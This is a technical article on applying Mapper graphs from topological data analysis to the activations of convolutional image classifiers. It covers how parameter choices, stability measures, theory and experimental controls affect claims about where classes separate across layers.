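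Users can also drag nodes in KeplerMapper's display, and the nodes stay where they are put, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Kepler Mapper*. According to the same notes, an upgrade of the drawing library made the layout deterministic, so a given graph now always looks the same when it loads. A published figure from an older version may be one of several layouts of the same graph. If the cat branch points towards the frogs, that is not evidence that cats are more like frogs than like ships.

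With an overlap below 50%, each edge connects clusters from neighbouring slices, so following an edge always leads to the next higher or lower range of norms. *TopoAct* shows this direction by colouring each node by the average norm of its points. The norms usually rise or fall steadily along a simple branch, while in a loop they rise along one side and fall along the other.

*Mapper Interactive* draws a pie chart of the class labels on each node. In the example, the core's pie would be half horse and half deer, and each of the other four would have a single colour. A pie shows only proportions, so a node with five horse points looks as uniform as one with five thousand. To show this difference, both programs can scale each node by the number of points in its cluster. Rathore and colleagues found that equal intervals produced some clusters with a handful of activations and others with thousands,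 and they caution that the three most common classes may describe such a large cluster poorly. The pies give a visual impression of how well a graph keeps classes apart, and purity is a numerical score for it.

The node sizes do not add up to the number of points in the cloud. In the example they add up to 16 for 12 points, because H2, H4, D2 and D4 each belong to two nodes. Noise lowers the total, because a point that DBSCAN rejects in every slice containing it appears nowhere in the graph. The drawing does not show that such points are missing, so a figure with clean single-class branches is more convincing if the number of rejected points is reported with it.

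*TopoAct* also draws some edges thicker than others, using the Jaccard index of the two clusters as the edge weight:

$$J(C, D) = \frac{|C \cap D|}{|C \cup D|}.$$

An edge's weight is the number of points its two clusters share divided by the number of distinct points in the two clusters together. It ranges from just above 0 for clusters that barely overlap to 1 for identical clusters. A single shared point is enough to create an edge, so without weights, an edge based on one shared point would look the same as one based on hundreds. For example, two clusters of 1,000 activations with one in common have an edge weight of 1/1,999, or about 0.0005. KeplerMapper's *Source code for kmapper.nerve* has a setting for the minimum number of shared points, with a default of 1. Raising it removes the edges with the fewest shared points, including some that may be due to a single unusual image.

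Babus and Nasrin point out that the graph is only one part of what Mapper computes. The program also records which points lie in each slice and cluster, and a drawing leaves most of this out. These membership lists are often useful for studying class separation. If a branching node contains both horses and deer, looking at the images may show whether the animals share a pose, a background or nothing obvious.

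### Running time

Computing the lens takes one pass through the data, and finding the edges only requires comparing lists of members. Clustering takes nearly all the time, because DBSCAN has to find the neighbours of every point. Ester and colleagues expected this to take time roughly proportional to N log N for N points, using a spatial index that finds neighbours without checking every pair. Such indexes generally lose their advantage in hundreds of dimensions, so programs that cluster activations often compute the distance between every pair of points in a slice.

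Slicing reduces this work considerably. If N points are spread evenly over n intervals with overlap q, each slice holds about N/(n(1 − q)) points, and the number of distances is about

$$n \cdot \frac12\left(\frac{N}{n(1-q)}\right)^2 = \frac{N^2}{2n(1-q)^2}.$$

For 300,000 points, 70 intervals and 30% overlap, this gives 1.3 billion distances, compared with 45 billion for the whole cloud. The real reduction is smaller, because activation norms have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so the middle slices contain many more points than the outer ones.

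*Mapper Interactive* computes the distances within each slice in one optimised operation and stores them in a table, where DBSCAN can look them up. The slices are independent, so the program can also process several at once. The table below gives the running times of *Mapper Interactive* and of KeplerMapper without this change. The tests used eight cores of a 16-core machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. The last column shows the number of points per interval, ignoring the overlap.

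| Activations | Points | Intervals | *Mapper Interactive* | KeplerMapper | Points per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, 512 dimensions | 300,000 | 200 | 100 s | 579 s | 1,500 |
| ResNet-18, 256 dimensions | 100,000 | 100 | 13 s | 58 s | 1,000 |
| ResNet-18, 256 dimensions | 1,000,000 | 500 | 266 s | 1,183 s | 2,000 |
| ResNet-18, 256 dimensions | 3,000,000 | 1,500 | 932 s | 3,740 s | 2,000 |

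*Mapper Interactive* reports a running time of about 3 minutes for a million points in 256 dimensions. The measured times are slightly longer, at 266 seconds on the processor and 203 seconds with a graphics card on a second machine. The competing package giotto-tda took 172 seconds when it used the same stored distances, so the speed comes from the method, which other programs can adopt.

These times also depend on the number of intervals, which the tests increased along with the number of points. Three million points took about 3.5 times as long as one million, close to what one would expect if the slices stay the same size. With the number of intervals fixed, tripling the points would multiply the number of distances by nine. For a million points, using 70 intervals instead of the 500 in the table would require about seven times as many distances.

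*TopoAct* took 15 to 30 minutes per layer for 300,000 points, even on much larger servers, while *Mapper Interactive* took 100 seconds in its speed test. This is partly because *TopoAct* used 70 intervals instead of 200, so its slices were nearly three times as large.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. The table of distances for a slice grows with the square of the number of points, and for 100,000 points it would take 80 gigabytes at the usual eight bytes per number. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes, the browser version of *Mapper Interactive* took 3 minutes for 100,000 points and an hour for 200,000. The extra distances alone can't explain that jump, so the laptop probably ran short of memory.

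### Software

KeplerMapper is the closest thing to a standard program for this work, and its developers still maintain it in 2026, though slowly. Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* entry for the package, retrieved in November 2026, lists the latest code change on 2 August and eight changes by two people over the preceding year. The latest release listed is version 2.1.0, which supports Python up to version 3.12. Users can replace the individual steps. Examples in the documentation use k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance; HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN; and DBSCAN with distances based on the angle between vectors instead of the straight-line distance.

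The R package mappeR implements Mapper, and RDocumentation dates its version 2.4.0 to 27 January 2026. Its introductory example uses 5,000 points along a figure-8 curve, with one coordinate as the lens, ten intervals and 25% overlap. The package uses hierarchical clustering by default, so copying the intervals from an activation study would not be enough to reproduce that study's graph. Its manual on R-universe defines edge weights by the Jaccard index, as *TopoAct* does.

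Other Python packages include giotto-tda, which fits into machine-learning pipelines, and Gudhi, a general toolkit for topological data analysis that needs other programs to draw the graph. tda-mapper uses faster neighbour searches and parallel processing to handle large, high-dimensional data sets. According to *zen_mapper.mapper module*, zen-mapper can keep the triangles and higher-dimensional parts of the nerve, which only matters with more than 50% overlap or more than one lens. *Mapper Interactive* is the most convenient of these programs for looking at class labels, because it draws the pie charts itself and lets the user select a branch and list its points.

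## How the settings shape the graph, and how stable it is

Depending on the settings, the same activations can produce a graph with a clear fork between two classes, a chain of mixed nodes, or almost no graph. With the L2 norm as the lens, the remaining settings are DBSCAN's clustering radius ε, the number of intervals and their overlap. Changing any of these can move the point where two classes seem to separate, even if the network stays the same.

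### Why the norm lens produces branches

*Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* shows graphs for layer 16 of ResNet-18 in which nodes with mixed labels have low norms and lie in the centre, and single-class branches lead away from them towards higher norms. The norm has no obvious connection with class. Purvine and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the pattern to future work, but elementary geometry may account for part of it.

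Suppose the activations of horses and deer point in two directions from the origin, with an angle θ between them. In a thin slice, all activations have nearly the same norm r, so the distance between a horse and a deer is

$$d = 2r\,\sin\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

The angle is the same in every slice, but the distance grows in proportion to r. DBSCAN links points that are at most ε apart, so it merges the two classes near the origin and separates them once the norm exceeds

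$$r^{*} = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sin(\theta/2)}.$$

For randomly sampled positions, Purvine and colleagues used ε = 8.71 at layer 16 and ε = 4.50 at layer 4. For each value, the table gives the norm at which two directions would separate.

| Angle between the classes | Split at layer 16 (ε = 8.71) | Split at layer 4 (ε = 4.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 60° | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 45° | 11.4 | 5.9 |
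| 30° | 16.8 | 8.7 |
| 15° | 33.4 | 17.2 |

Two classes separated by the same angle at every norm would therefore produce a mixed core and two branches. With ten classes at various angles, the graph would look like a tree in which the most similar classes separate last. The position of each fork would depend on both ε and the angle between the classes.

The activations of a real class spread around its main direction rather than lying on a single ray. DBSCAN joins two classes through their closest members, so for real classes θ is the angle of the gap between them. If there is no gap, they stay merged at any norm. Distances within a class also grow with the norm, and there are fewer activations at high norms to fill the space, so at high enough norms a class breaks into fragments or noise. A single-class branch can therefore exist only between the norm where the classes separate and the norm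 where the class fragments.

There is some evidence that branches follow directions. Rathore and colleagues examined a fork from layer 4c of InceptionV1, with animal legs on one branch and human faces on the other. They projected its activations onto a plane with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The two branches lay along distinct directions, and a second fork gave the same result. When they also projected about 86,000 neighbouring activations, those from the fork stood out as separate clusters. They conclude that the fork is not spurious. The projections rule out an accident of the graph drawing, but DBSCAN had already selected these activations because they lay apart, so the check can't show that new images would produce the same fork.

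The core could also be mixed because weak activations contain little information about the class. A patch of plain sky, for example, gives the network little to respond to, whatever the photograph's label. Clustering by angle instead of straight-line distance would help distinguish the two explanations. In the twelve-point example, it would give one chain of horses and one of deer, with no core, because every horse lies in one direction and every deer in another. If real activations still formed a mixed core, their directions would be mixed at low norms. Rathore and colleagues already used an angle-based distance for one of their BERT graphs.

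### The clustering radius

With ε = 1.5, the twelve-point example gave one mixed node and a branch of two nodes for each class. With ε = 3.5, the lowest slice still forms one mixed cluster. The middle slice now does too, because H2 and D2 are only 2 apart. In the top slice, the closest horse and deer are 4 apart, so the classes separate there. The split has moved out by one interval:

```
                           far horse
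                          /
inner core — outer core —
                          \
                           far deer
```

Working through all values of ε gives four different results for the same twelve points:

| ε | Nodes | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | Empty, because every point is noise |
| From 1 to just below 2 | 5 | One mixed node and two branches of two nodes |
| From 2 to just below 4 | 4 | Two mixed nodes and two branches of one node |
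| 4 or more | 3 | A chain of mixed nodes with no fork |

A large ε makes well-separated classes look like the mixed classes of an early layer.

Purvine and colleagues set ε at the bend, or "elbow", in the sorted distances to each point's fifth nearest neighbour, as Rathore and colleagues did for some of their graphs. The number five matches minPts. If the bend is gradual, a range of values may be reasonable.

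Purvine and colleagues obtained these values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Positions used | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 4.50 | 6.80 | 7.69 | 5.04 | 4.22 | 8.71 |
| All | 3.50 | 4.50 | 5.41 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 8.52 |
| Top foreground position | 4.99 | 8.51 | 11.87 | 9.29 | 8.50 | 10.65 |
| Top background position | 4.85 | 8.20 | 12.41 | 9.20 | 8.19 | 12.09 |

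For randomly sampled positions, the radius ε rises up to layer 12, falls by almost half by layer 15 and then doubles at layer 16. At layer 15, ε is twice as large for the foreground graph as for the random one. Purvine and colleagues find class separation more obvious in the foreground graph at that layer, but the sampling rule may not be the only reason, because the graphs also differ in ε.

The value of ε needs some adjustment between layers. If a layer multiplied all its activations by ten, every distance would grow tenfold, but the classes would be no better separated. The formula for the split depends only on the ratio of norm to ε, so with a fixed ε the split would partly reflect the scale of each layer's activations.

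Rathore and colleagues published graphs of InceptionV1 using both a fixed ε and elbow values. They set the fixed ε to 1,000, which they estimated from distances in the middle layer. The elbow values ranged from 1,750 in module 4a to 260 in module 5b. In 5b, the fixed ε is almost four times the elbow value, so it merges clusters that the elbow value may keep apart. In 4a, it is little more than half the elbow value, so it splits clusters that the elbow value may merge.

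The elbow also depends on the data, because the distance to the fifth neighbour varies with how many points the cloud contains, how many dimensions they fill and how tightly they cluster. How tightly the points cluster is part of what the graph is meant to show. At layer 4, a mixed graph could mean that the classes point in similar directions, or that most norms are too small relative to ε for the classes to separate. The value of ε alone is not enough to tell which, but printing the range of norms divided by ε next to each graph would help.

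A value of ε also can't be reused for another network. For the last layers of networks trained on ImageNet, Purvine and colleagues used 51.5 for ResNet-18 and 25.0 for InceptionV1, again with random positions. But they kept ε the same when they added noise to the CIFAR-10 images, so that the graphs would be comparable.

### Intervals, overlap and norms in high dimensions

The norm would be a poor lens for random high-dimensional vectors because their norms are nearly equal. If a vector has c independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its norm is close to √c, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large c is. For 512 coordinates, the norm is about 22.6, and the standard deviation is about 3% of that.

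The activation norms that Rathore and colleagues measured vary much more, but their distribution is bell-shaped, so intervals of equal length contain very different numbers of points. As a rough illustration, if 50,000 norms followed a normal curve and the range within four standard deviations of the mean were divided into 40 equal intervals, an interval next to the mean would contain almost 4,000 points, ignoring the overlap, while one just beyond three standard deviations would contain about 33. In the published graphs, the single-class branches are at the high-norm end, where data are scarce and the existence of a node can depend on a few images.

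Rathore and colleagues think the best remedy for their very uneven cluster sizes is an adaptive cover, with about the same number of points in each interval, but they leave it for future work. This would make the clusters easier to compare, but the graph would show less about where along the norm the classes separate. In the same illustration, each interval would contain 1,250 points, and the last one would start at about two standard deviations above the mean. That interval would replace ten of the equal-length intervals, so a branch of ten nodes at the high-norm end would shrink to one.

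Using more intervals can remove detail from the graph. If the twelve-point example uses 12 intervals instead of three, with the same range, overlap and ε = 1.5, each slice contains points of only one length. H1 and D1 are close enough to form a cluster, which appears twice because their length falls where two intervals overlap. Every other point is either alone in its slice or more than 1.5 from the only other point there, so DBSCAN labels it as noise. The graph therefore loses ten of the twelve points, including both single-class branches, and keeps only the mixed core.

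The overlap determines how easily clusters connect. If it is too small, few points lie in two slices, and a branch can break into disconnected pieces. A larger overlap creates more edges, but it also widens every slice, so DBSCAN is more likely to merge two classes through a chain of neighbours.

Newer methods try to reduce the number of settings the user must choose. *Homology-Preserving Dimensionality Reduction via Adaptive Mapper and Landmark Isomap* (2026) builds on the fact that Mapper needs at least three intervals across a loop to detect it. Its method derives intervals of unequal length and overlap from the data, removes redundant ones and chooses DBSCAN's settings automatically. It is designed to preserve loops, so it may not place intervals where two classes split.

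*MAPLE* (2026) makes predictions from Mapper's local groups and selects its cover from the data. In a study of class separation, a researcher who chose the cover that best predicts the class labels would be using those labels to build the graph, so its single-class branches would not be independent evidence of separation.

Other variants of Mapper change the construction itself. Ball Mapper, for example, uses no lens; it covers the points directly with balls of one chosen radius and connects balls that share points. If a fork between two classes also appeared in a Ball Mapper graph, slicing by norm could not have caused it. Experience from other fields is only of limited help in judging the norm lens, because the L2 norm does not appear in the list of Mapper studies compiled by Madukpe and colleagues, where PCA is the most common lens.

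### Measuring instability

A graph is unstable if a slightly different sample of points, with the same settings, gives a noticeably different result. Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2019), in *A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms*, turn this into a number. Mapper assigns each point x a set of clusters f(x), which contains more than one cluster if x lies in an overlap. If two runs give the assignments f and g for the same n points, the distance between them is

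$$D_M(f,g) = \min_{\pi}\; \frac1n \,\#\{\,j : f(x_j) \neq \pi g(x_j)\,\},$$

where π renames the clusters within each slice to match the two runs as well as possible. The distance is the share of points whose cluster membership changes. Instability is the average distance between the results of two random samples.

Belchí and colleagues estimate Mapper's instability from one data set by dividing the points into k equal parts and leaving out each part in turn. They run Mapper on the k reduced sets, measure the distance between each pair of results on the points that both sets contain, and average the distances.

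Belchí and colleagues measured the instability of Mapper graphs built from 5,000 points scattered around two concentric circles, with 17 intervals and 35% overlap. As they increased ε from 0.06 to 0.09, instability fell because small spurious pieces disappeared from the graph. Instability rose sharply just above 0.1, when the inner circle lost detail, again at about 0.32, when the inner circle vanished, and at about 0.45, when the two circles began to merge. Because the graph was most unstable at the values of ε where its structure changed, they suggest choosing settings where instability is at a local minimum.

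In a second experiment, with 1,000 points, they varied the number of intervals from 2 to 22 and the overlap from 2.5% to 50%. Even whether the number of intervals was odd or even affected when the inner circle appeared as a loop. The measure had several local minima with different graphs, so it narrows the choice of settings but doesn't determine it. *Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Customer Segmentation* (2025), which applies Mapper to banking data, similarly found that optimising for stability gave a region of acceptable settings but no single best one.

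The same kind of sweep would be feasible for activations. The second experiment covered 420 combinations of intervals and overlap. *Mapper Interactive* took 13 seconds to process 100,000 activations from ResNet-18 with 100 intervals. At that speed, 420 graphs would take about an hour and a half, and repeating each on 100 subsamples would take about six days per layer. Comparing the graphs would take more time, and settings with few intervals would run more slowly.

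However, the measure can miss changes in class separation because it gives every point equal weight, so small branches hardly affect it. A branch with 50 of 50,000 activations could appear in only half of the subsamples while changing the membership of only 0.1% of the points. A researcher interested in a particular fork should count how often it appears, as well as measuring the overall instability.

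A graph can be stable without being accurate. A graph with one node for the whole cloud would be perfectly stable but useless. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (Sen, Singh and Tiwari, 2026) compares several Mapper variants on stability, cluster quality and how well the graph preserves the shape of the data. It finds that these aims often conflict and that no variant is best at all three. Very fine covers can also produce a rapidly growing number of false loops, which the paper calls "topological explosion".

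Their tests of shape used a noisy circle and a rolled-up sheet with a hole, whose true topology is known. They also tested stability on 1,797 handwritten digits with 64 coordinates each, but left these out of the shape comparison because nobody knows their true topology. Nobody knows the true topology of activations either, so repeated runs can show whether a branch is reproducible, but there is no known correct graph to compare it with.

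### What the theory can guarantee

A theorem could in principle replace much of this trial and error. Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, derive settings from the data and give a bound on the error. They study a simple version of Mapper in which two points in a slice belong to the same cluster if a chain of steps no longer than δ connects them. It resembles DBSCAN without noise, with δ in the role of ε. If the intervals have length ℓ, and M is the mapper graph and R the Reeb graph of the underlying shape, then under certain conditions

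$$d(M, R) \le \ell + 2\,\omega(\delta).$$

Here ω(δ) limits how much the lens can change between two points δ apart. For the L2 norm, the triangle inequality allows ω(δ) = δ. The distance d compares the branches and loops of the two graphs by the range of lens values each spans, but does not account for how they are arranged. A branch counts as significant if its span is more than twice the error.

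One easily checked condition is that two sample points within δ of each other must differ in lens value by less than the overlap between intervals. Otherwise there might be no slice containing both points, and the graph could lose a real connection. Substituting the layer-16 value ε = 8.71 for δ gives an idea of the scale. With Purvine and colleagues' overlap of 25%, an interval length of about 35 would always satisfy the condition. The error bound would then be about 52 units of norm, so a branch would have to span more than 100 to be significant. This worst-case calculation is probably too cautious to confirm any branch in that layer.

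The other conditions concern the shape and the sample. Carrière and colleagues assume that the points are independent draws from a smooth, compact surface, possibly of high dimension, and that δ is small compared with how sharply the surface bends. The sample must also leave no large gaps. To ensure this, they require constants a and b such that a ball B(x, t) of radius t around any point x of the surface has probability

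$$P\big(B(x,t)\big) \ge \min(1,\; a\,t^{\,b}).$$

A distribution is called (a, b)-standard if a ball of radius r around any point of its support has probability at least $\min(1, ar^b)$, and b is roughly the number of dimensions that the data fill. If a and b are known, formulas give the interval length and δ, the distance within which points are connected, with an overlap between one third and one half. No other method's error can shrink substantially faster as the sample grows, but the rate depends heavily on b. For the norm lens, halving the error takes roughly $2^b$ times as many points, or four times as many in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten.

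If a and b are unknown, Carrière and colleagues estimate δ from a subset of the data. For 50,000 activations, the subset would have fewer than about 4,600 points, and δ would be the greatest distance from any activation to its nearest neighbour in the subset. One isolated activation could therefore make δ very large. Carrière and colleagues acknowledge that Mapper is not robust to outliers.

Rathore and colleagues decided that this framework did not apply to their data. They accepted that activations may lie in a bounded region, but could not verify that the activations' distribution is (a, b)-standard or that 300,000 vectors are enough to approximate the underlying space. Taking several positions from each photograph would also violate the assumption of independent draws. The smoothness condition is doubtful too, because it excludes two rays that meet at a corner, which is the simplest picture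 of two classes separating.

They instead followed the common practice of trying a grid of settings and preferring those that give stable structures. Carrière and colleagues correctly object that this practice offers no statistical guarantee, but a guarantee is of little use if nobody can check its assumptions. For activations, stable structures across a wide grid are currently more useful evidence.

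Brown, Bobrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Convergence and Stability of Random Mapper Graphs*, do not require a smooth surface and allow some noise. They prove that for a fixed cover U,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P\big(d_R(M_n, R) \le \mathrm{res}(U)\big) = 1,$$

where $M_n$ is a variant of the mapper graph built from n points, $d_R$ is a distance between graphs of this type and res(U) is the resolution of the cover. With enough data, the graph is almost certain to be as close to the Reeb graph as the interval lengths allow. Adding more images cannot guarantee a smaller error than this, and the theorem doesn't specify how many images are enough. It also applies to an "enhanced" mapper graph based on an estimate of the density, not directly to the DBSCAN graphs in studies of activations. Rathore and colleagues, who share an author with this paper, describe the gap between theory and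 practice as still large.

*Building confidence regions for Reeb graphs using the interleaving distance* (Pegoraro, Conforti and Carrière, 2026) first estimates the Reeb graph from a network of neighbouring points and calculates which features are statistically significant. It then uses Mapper only to produce a simpler drawing of the result, so the choice of intervals no longer affects the statistical test. The test still requires either (a, b)-standard sampling or an estimate of the sample's gaps from subsets.

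### Tuning until the expected picture appears

When no automatic rule chooses the settings, a person does, and that person usually knows what a successful graph would look like. Rathore and colleagues concede that users "may simply tune the parameters until they see what they want to see", and regard this confirmation bias as unavoidable until automatic tuning is available.

Purvine and colleagues tuned the Mapper settings by hand and settled on 40 intervals, 25% overlap and a minPts of 5. They used these values for all six layers, so no layer had a cover tailored to it. But a shared cover could still put the early layers at a disadvantage if someone chose it because it gave clear branches in a late layer. A fair comparison would also include the settings that show the most separation in each early layer.

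Rathore and colleagues published six sets of ImageNet graphs that readers can explore, covering three overlaps and two ways of choosing ε, but their examples come from different sets. The leg and face fork uses the elbow value of ε, while a fork between birds and mammals uses the fixed value. For ResNet-18, they present two forks from the same layer with different covers. The horse and deer fork uses 40 intervals with 20% overlap, and the frog and cat fork uses 100 intervals with 40% overlap. Both forks may well be real, but readers would need to see each one at the other's settings to know how much it depends on the cover.

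Loughrey, Orr and colleagues (2020), in *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs*, looked for groups with unusually high survival among 1,027 breast cancer patients. They generated 1,000 random lenses of each of three types and searched the resulting graphs automatically. Each type produced at least one graph with such a group, but the groups were very different. In one, two thirds of the patients had tumours without oestrogen receptors, compared with about 5% in another.

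These groups could reflect several real subtypes or be products of the search. If only one random lens in 200 gave a striking graph by chance, a search through 1,000 lenses would find at least one such graph more than 99% of the time. Loughrey and colleagues name overfitting as a problem for future work and plan to look for the groups in a second set of patients.

Even with the settings fixed, people can disagree about what a graph shows. Purvine and colleagues see notable class separation at earlier layers when they sample foreground or background positions, but Ballester and colleagues write that this separation is not evident from the experiments.

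### Controls

The simplest safeguard is to choose the settings before looking at the class labels. Mapper does not use the labels, so a researcher can hide the class colours, find a range of settings that gives a stable graph, and only then show them. The researcher could still tune the settings to produce branches, but not to produce branches that match particular classes.

A sweep can then test a specific claim, such as that the graph forks between horses and deer at layer 16. The results should include the share of settings at which the fork appears and list the settings at which it doesn't. The sweep should vary both the cover and ε, with ε kept near the elbow value, because the twelve-point example shows that changing ε alone can create, move or remove a fork.

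Building the graph from random halves of the images shows whether a branch depends on a few photographs, and building it from test images shows whether the branch also appears outside the training set. Retraining the network from new random starting weights would show whether the branch is specific to one training run. Purvine and colleagues built their mapper graphs from a single trained model, although they repeated their persistent homology experiments with 100 models.

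An untrained network controls for the settings as well as the size of the receptive fields. If its graphs had single-class branches similar to those of the trained network, the architecture, the images or the settings would be enough to explain the branches. Each network needs its own elbow value of ε, because random weights can change the scale of the activations.

Shuffling the labels takes less computation, because only the graph's colours change. It shows how many single-class nodes would occur by chance. With ten equally common classes, the probability that five activations from five different images all share a label is 1 in 10,000, so even small single-class clusters should be rare. If the cloud contains several positions per image, the shuffle must keep one label per image. Five neighbouring positions from one photograph then still share a label, as they do under the real labels,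 so they don't count as evidence of class separation.

Passing this test shows only that activations and labels are related. Raw pixels would probably pass it too, since ships often have blue surroundings and frogs usually don't. A stricter test is to train a new network on shuffled labels. If its graph had equally clear branches, clear branches alone would only be evidence that a network has fitted its training images. Neither Rathore and colleagues nor Purvine and colleagues report an untrained network or shuffled labels as a control for their mapper graphs.

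## What the graphs show from early to late layers

Most published mapper graphs of image classifiers come from late layers, where images of different classes usually lie on different branches. Evidence about earlier layers is much more limited, because only Rathore et al. and Purvine et al. compared several layers of the same network.

### Cats and dogs in VGG16

The earliest of these studies, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis*, used Ayasdi's commercial software to build a graph of 5,000 photographs of ten cat and dog breeds. It used PCA coordinates as the lenses and a Euclidean distance that scales every coordinate to the same spread. It set the software's resolution, which controls the number of nodes, to 50 and the gain, which controls the number of edges, to 3.

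The colour of each node shows how accurately VGG16 labelled the photographs in it, not which breeds it contains. The graph therefore helps find errors, but it doesn't show whether the breeds, or even the cats and dogs, separate. One group of nodes with high accuracy contained close-ups of Persian cats against plain backgrounds. A group with low accuracy, in the middle of the graph, included caged cougars and panthers that VGG16 had labelled as apes. The study attributes these errors to the training data, arguing that VGG16 was trained on many photographs of chimpanzees in zoos and learned to associate cages with apes. This is plausible, but the study didn't examine the training photographs or test VGG16 on big cats without cages.

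The graph can't show a change between layers either, because each point combines two layers. The fully connected layer contributes only VGG16's scores for its 1,000 classes. Since every coordinate has the same spread, these scores make up about 1% of the squared distance between two photographs on average.

A second graph in the study used the pixels of 2,000 random photographs. Those from classes that VGG16 often misclassified formed roughly four groups, including one of shiny objects and one of dark or faded pictures. In the graph of activations, the misclassified cats and dogs formed a single dense group. The two graphs contain different photographs, and ten breeds of cats and dogs allow fewer kinds of error than most of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so this difference does not show that the network merged several kinds of error into one.

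### Horses and deer in ResNet-18

Rathore and colleagues found a clearer case of class separation in ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 images and one random position per image. In the last layer, a node of horses and deer splits into two branches, one of deer and one of horses. None of the earlier layers had such a clear fork between the two classes. A second fork in the last layer splits a node of frogs and cats into one branch with only frogs and another with only cats.

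The last layer of such an accurate network should show some separation, so the result for the earlier layers is more informative. Rathore and colleagues report that result in a single sentence, without the settings they used for those layers. They conclude that the graphs show the layer at which the network first differentiates between horses and deer. More cautiously, the last layer is the first in which DBSCAN finds a gap between the two classes. An earlier layer may already contain features that distinguish most horses from most deer without leaving such a gap.

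The graphs also come from slightly before the end of the network. They show layer 4.1.bn2, which in the usual code for ResNet-18 is the output of the last convolution after a rescaling step. The network then adds the values carried by the shortcut and replaces negative totals with zero, before averaging the positions and computing the label. The classes could be further apart in those final activations than in the graphs.

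Frogs and cats share a node, and Rathore and colleagues point out that the two have similar postures. If this is why they share it, the node groups them by how they look in photographs rather than by how closely related they are.

### Branches and loops in InceptionV1

The InceptionV1 graphs of Rathore and colleagues all use 70 intervals. To help users interpret a node, the software shows the most common classes in its cluster alongside an image generated to produce roughly the cluster's average activation.

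Groups of classes separate most clearly in module 5a, with 30% overlap and the fixed ε of 1,000. The graph forks from a node of 398 activations that mixes birds and dogs, such as oystercatchers and Brittany spaniels. One branch contains mainly birds, including bee-eaters, robins and lorikeets, and its generated images show an eye and a beak in profile. The other contains mainly mammals, including many dog breeds, wolves and foxes, and its images show eyes and snouts. Colour and texture vary along both branches. The elbow value of ε for this module is 790, so the fork exists at a radius about a quarter larger than the usual choice, which makes it less likely that the branches are fragments created by too small a radius.

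Some forks do not separate classes. One in module 4c starts from a node of 136 activations, and all its clusters contain vehicles, such as minibuses, police vans, fire engines and limousines. One branch seems to correspond to dark round wheels and the other to tread-like patterns. The same module also has a fork between legs and faces. Each photograph contributes only one position, so two photographs of minibuses can be on different branches if one position falls on a wheel and the other on a ridged surface.

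The loops that Rathore and colleagues describe also follow parts of objects. In module 4d, with 30% overlap and ε = 1,000, six clusters form a ring, and dogs and foxes are among the most common classes in each. Around the ring, the generated images change from body fur to the fur around the nose, then to ears, then to an unclear mixture that includes Siamese cats and hogs, and finally to eyes and noses. The classes stay much the same throughout, so the loop is not evidence of class separation.

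In module 5b, two nodes with many connections each lead to square, round, pointed and bottle-shaped objects. One leads to objects such as envelopes, bowls, hammers and beer bottles, and the other to objects such as vests, dough, ladles and whiskey jugs. Rathore and colleagues call their observations about this graph speculative. If the pattern is real, even the last module organises some activations by shape as well as by class.

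In their supplement, Rathore and colleagues compare all nine modules, using 30% overlap and the elbow values of ε. The graphs of deeper modules have more nodes with many connections and more "islands", small components disconnected from the rest. They interpret both as signs that activations separate further with depth, but they don't give counts for either.

An island can also appear where the data are sparse. Each module's cloud has 300,000 points, but the number of dimensions rises from 256 in module 3a to 1,024 in 5b, so the points may well be sparser in the deeper modules. Rathore and colleagues leave following individual branching nodes from one module to the next for future work. Their comparison therefore shows how the general appearance of the graphs changes, but not where a particular pair of ImageNet classes separates.

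### The order in which classes separate

*Mapper Interactive* includes a graph of all ten CIFAR-10 classes in the last layer of ResNet-18, with 40 intervals, 20% overlap, ε = 8.71 and minPts = 5. Each class has its own branch, but deer and horses leave the mixed core on a shared branch that forks further out. Automobiles and trucks do the same from a different node. According to the paper, this means that deer and horses are more similar to each other than to the other classes, as are automobiles and trucks.

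This interpretation makes sense if the classes lie in different directions from the origin, because classes separated by a smaller angle then split at a higher norm. For example, if deer and horses were 30° apart and both were 60° from every other class, then with ε = 8.71 the pair would leave the core at a norm of 8.7 and split from each other at 16.8.

The tree describes similarity within a single layer, so a fork far out on a branch doesn't mean that deer and horses separate late in the network. The position of the fork also depends on the closest members of the two classes, so a few ambiguous photographs can keep two otherwise distinct classes on the same branch. *Mapper Interactive* discusses only two pairs of classes and gives no result for cats and dogs, an equally obvious pair.

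Studies that don't use Mapper also find that convolutional networks group similar classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) examined the errors of several networks on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet contest. It tabulated how often a network confuses each pair of classes and put similar classes next to each other in the table. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts, and each block contained smaller blocks. The two main blocks were already visible after AlexNet, a network from 2012, had gone through the training images once.

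Some of the similarities are between classes in different categories, such as frogs and cats. In InceptionV1, some neurons that respond to wheeled vehicles also respond strongly to mammals. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute this to poses that vehicles and mammals share.

They also tested whether the hierarchy is useful for training. They added branches to AlexNet that made its early layers sort images into a few broad groups and its later layers sort them into more, narrower groups, then removed the branches after training. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.0% of images, down from 19.6%.

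Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of each layer to find out where in a network the groups separate. Early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output layer, but finer distinctions required deeper layers. For some visually simple classes, such as ping-pong balls, an intermediate layer of InceptionV1 gave better results than its output layer.

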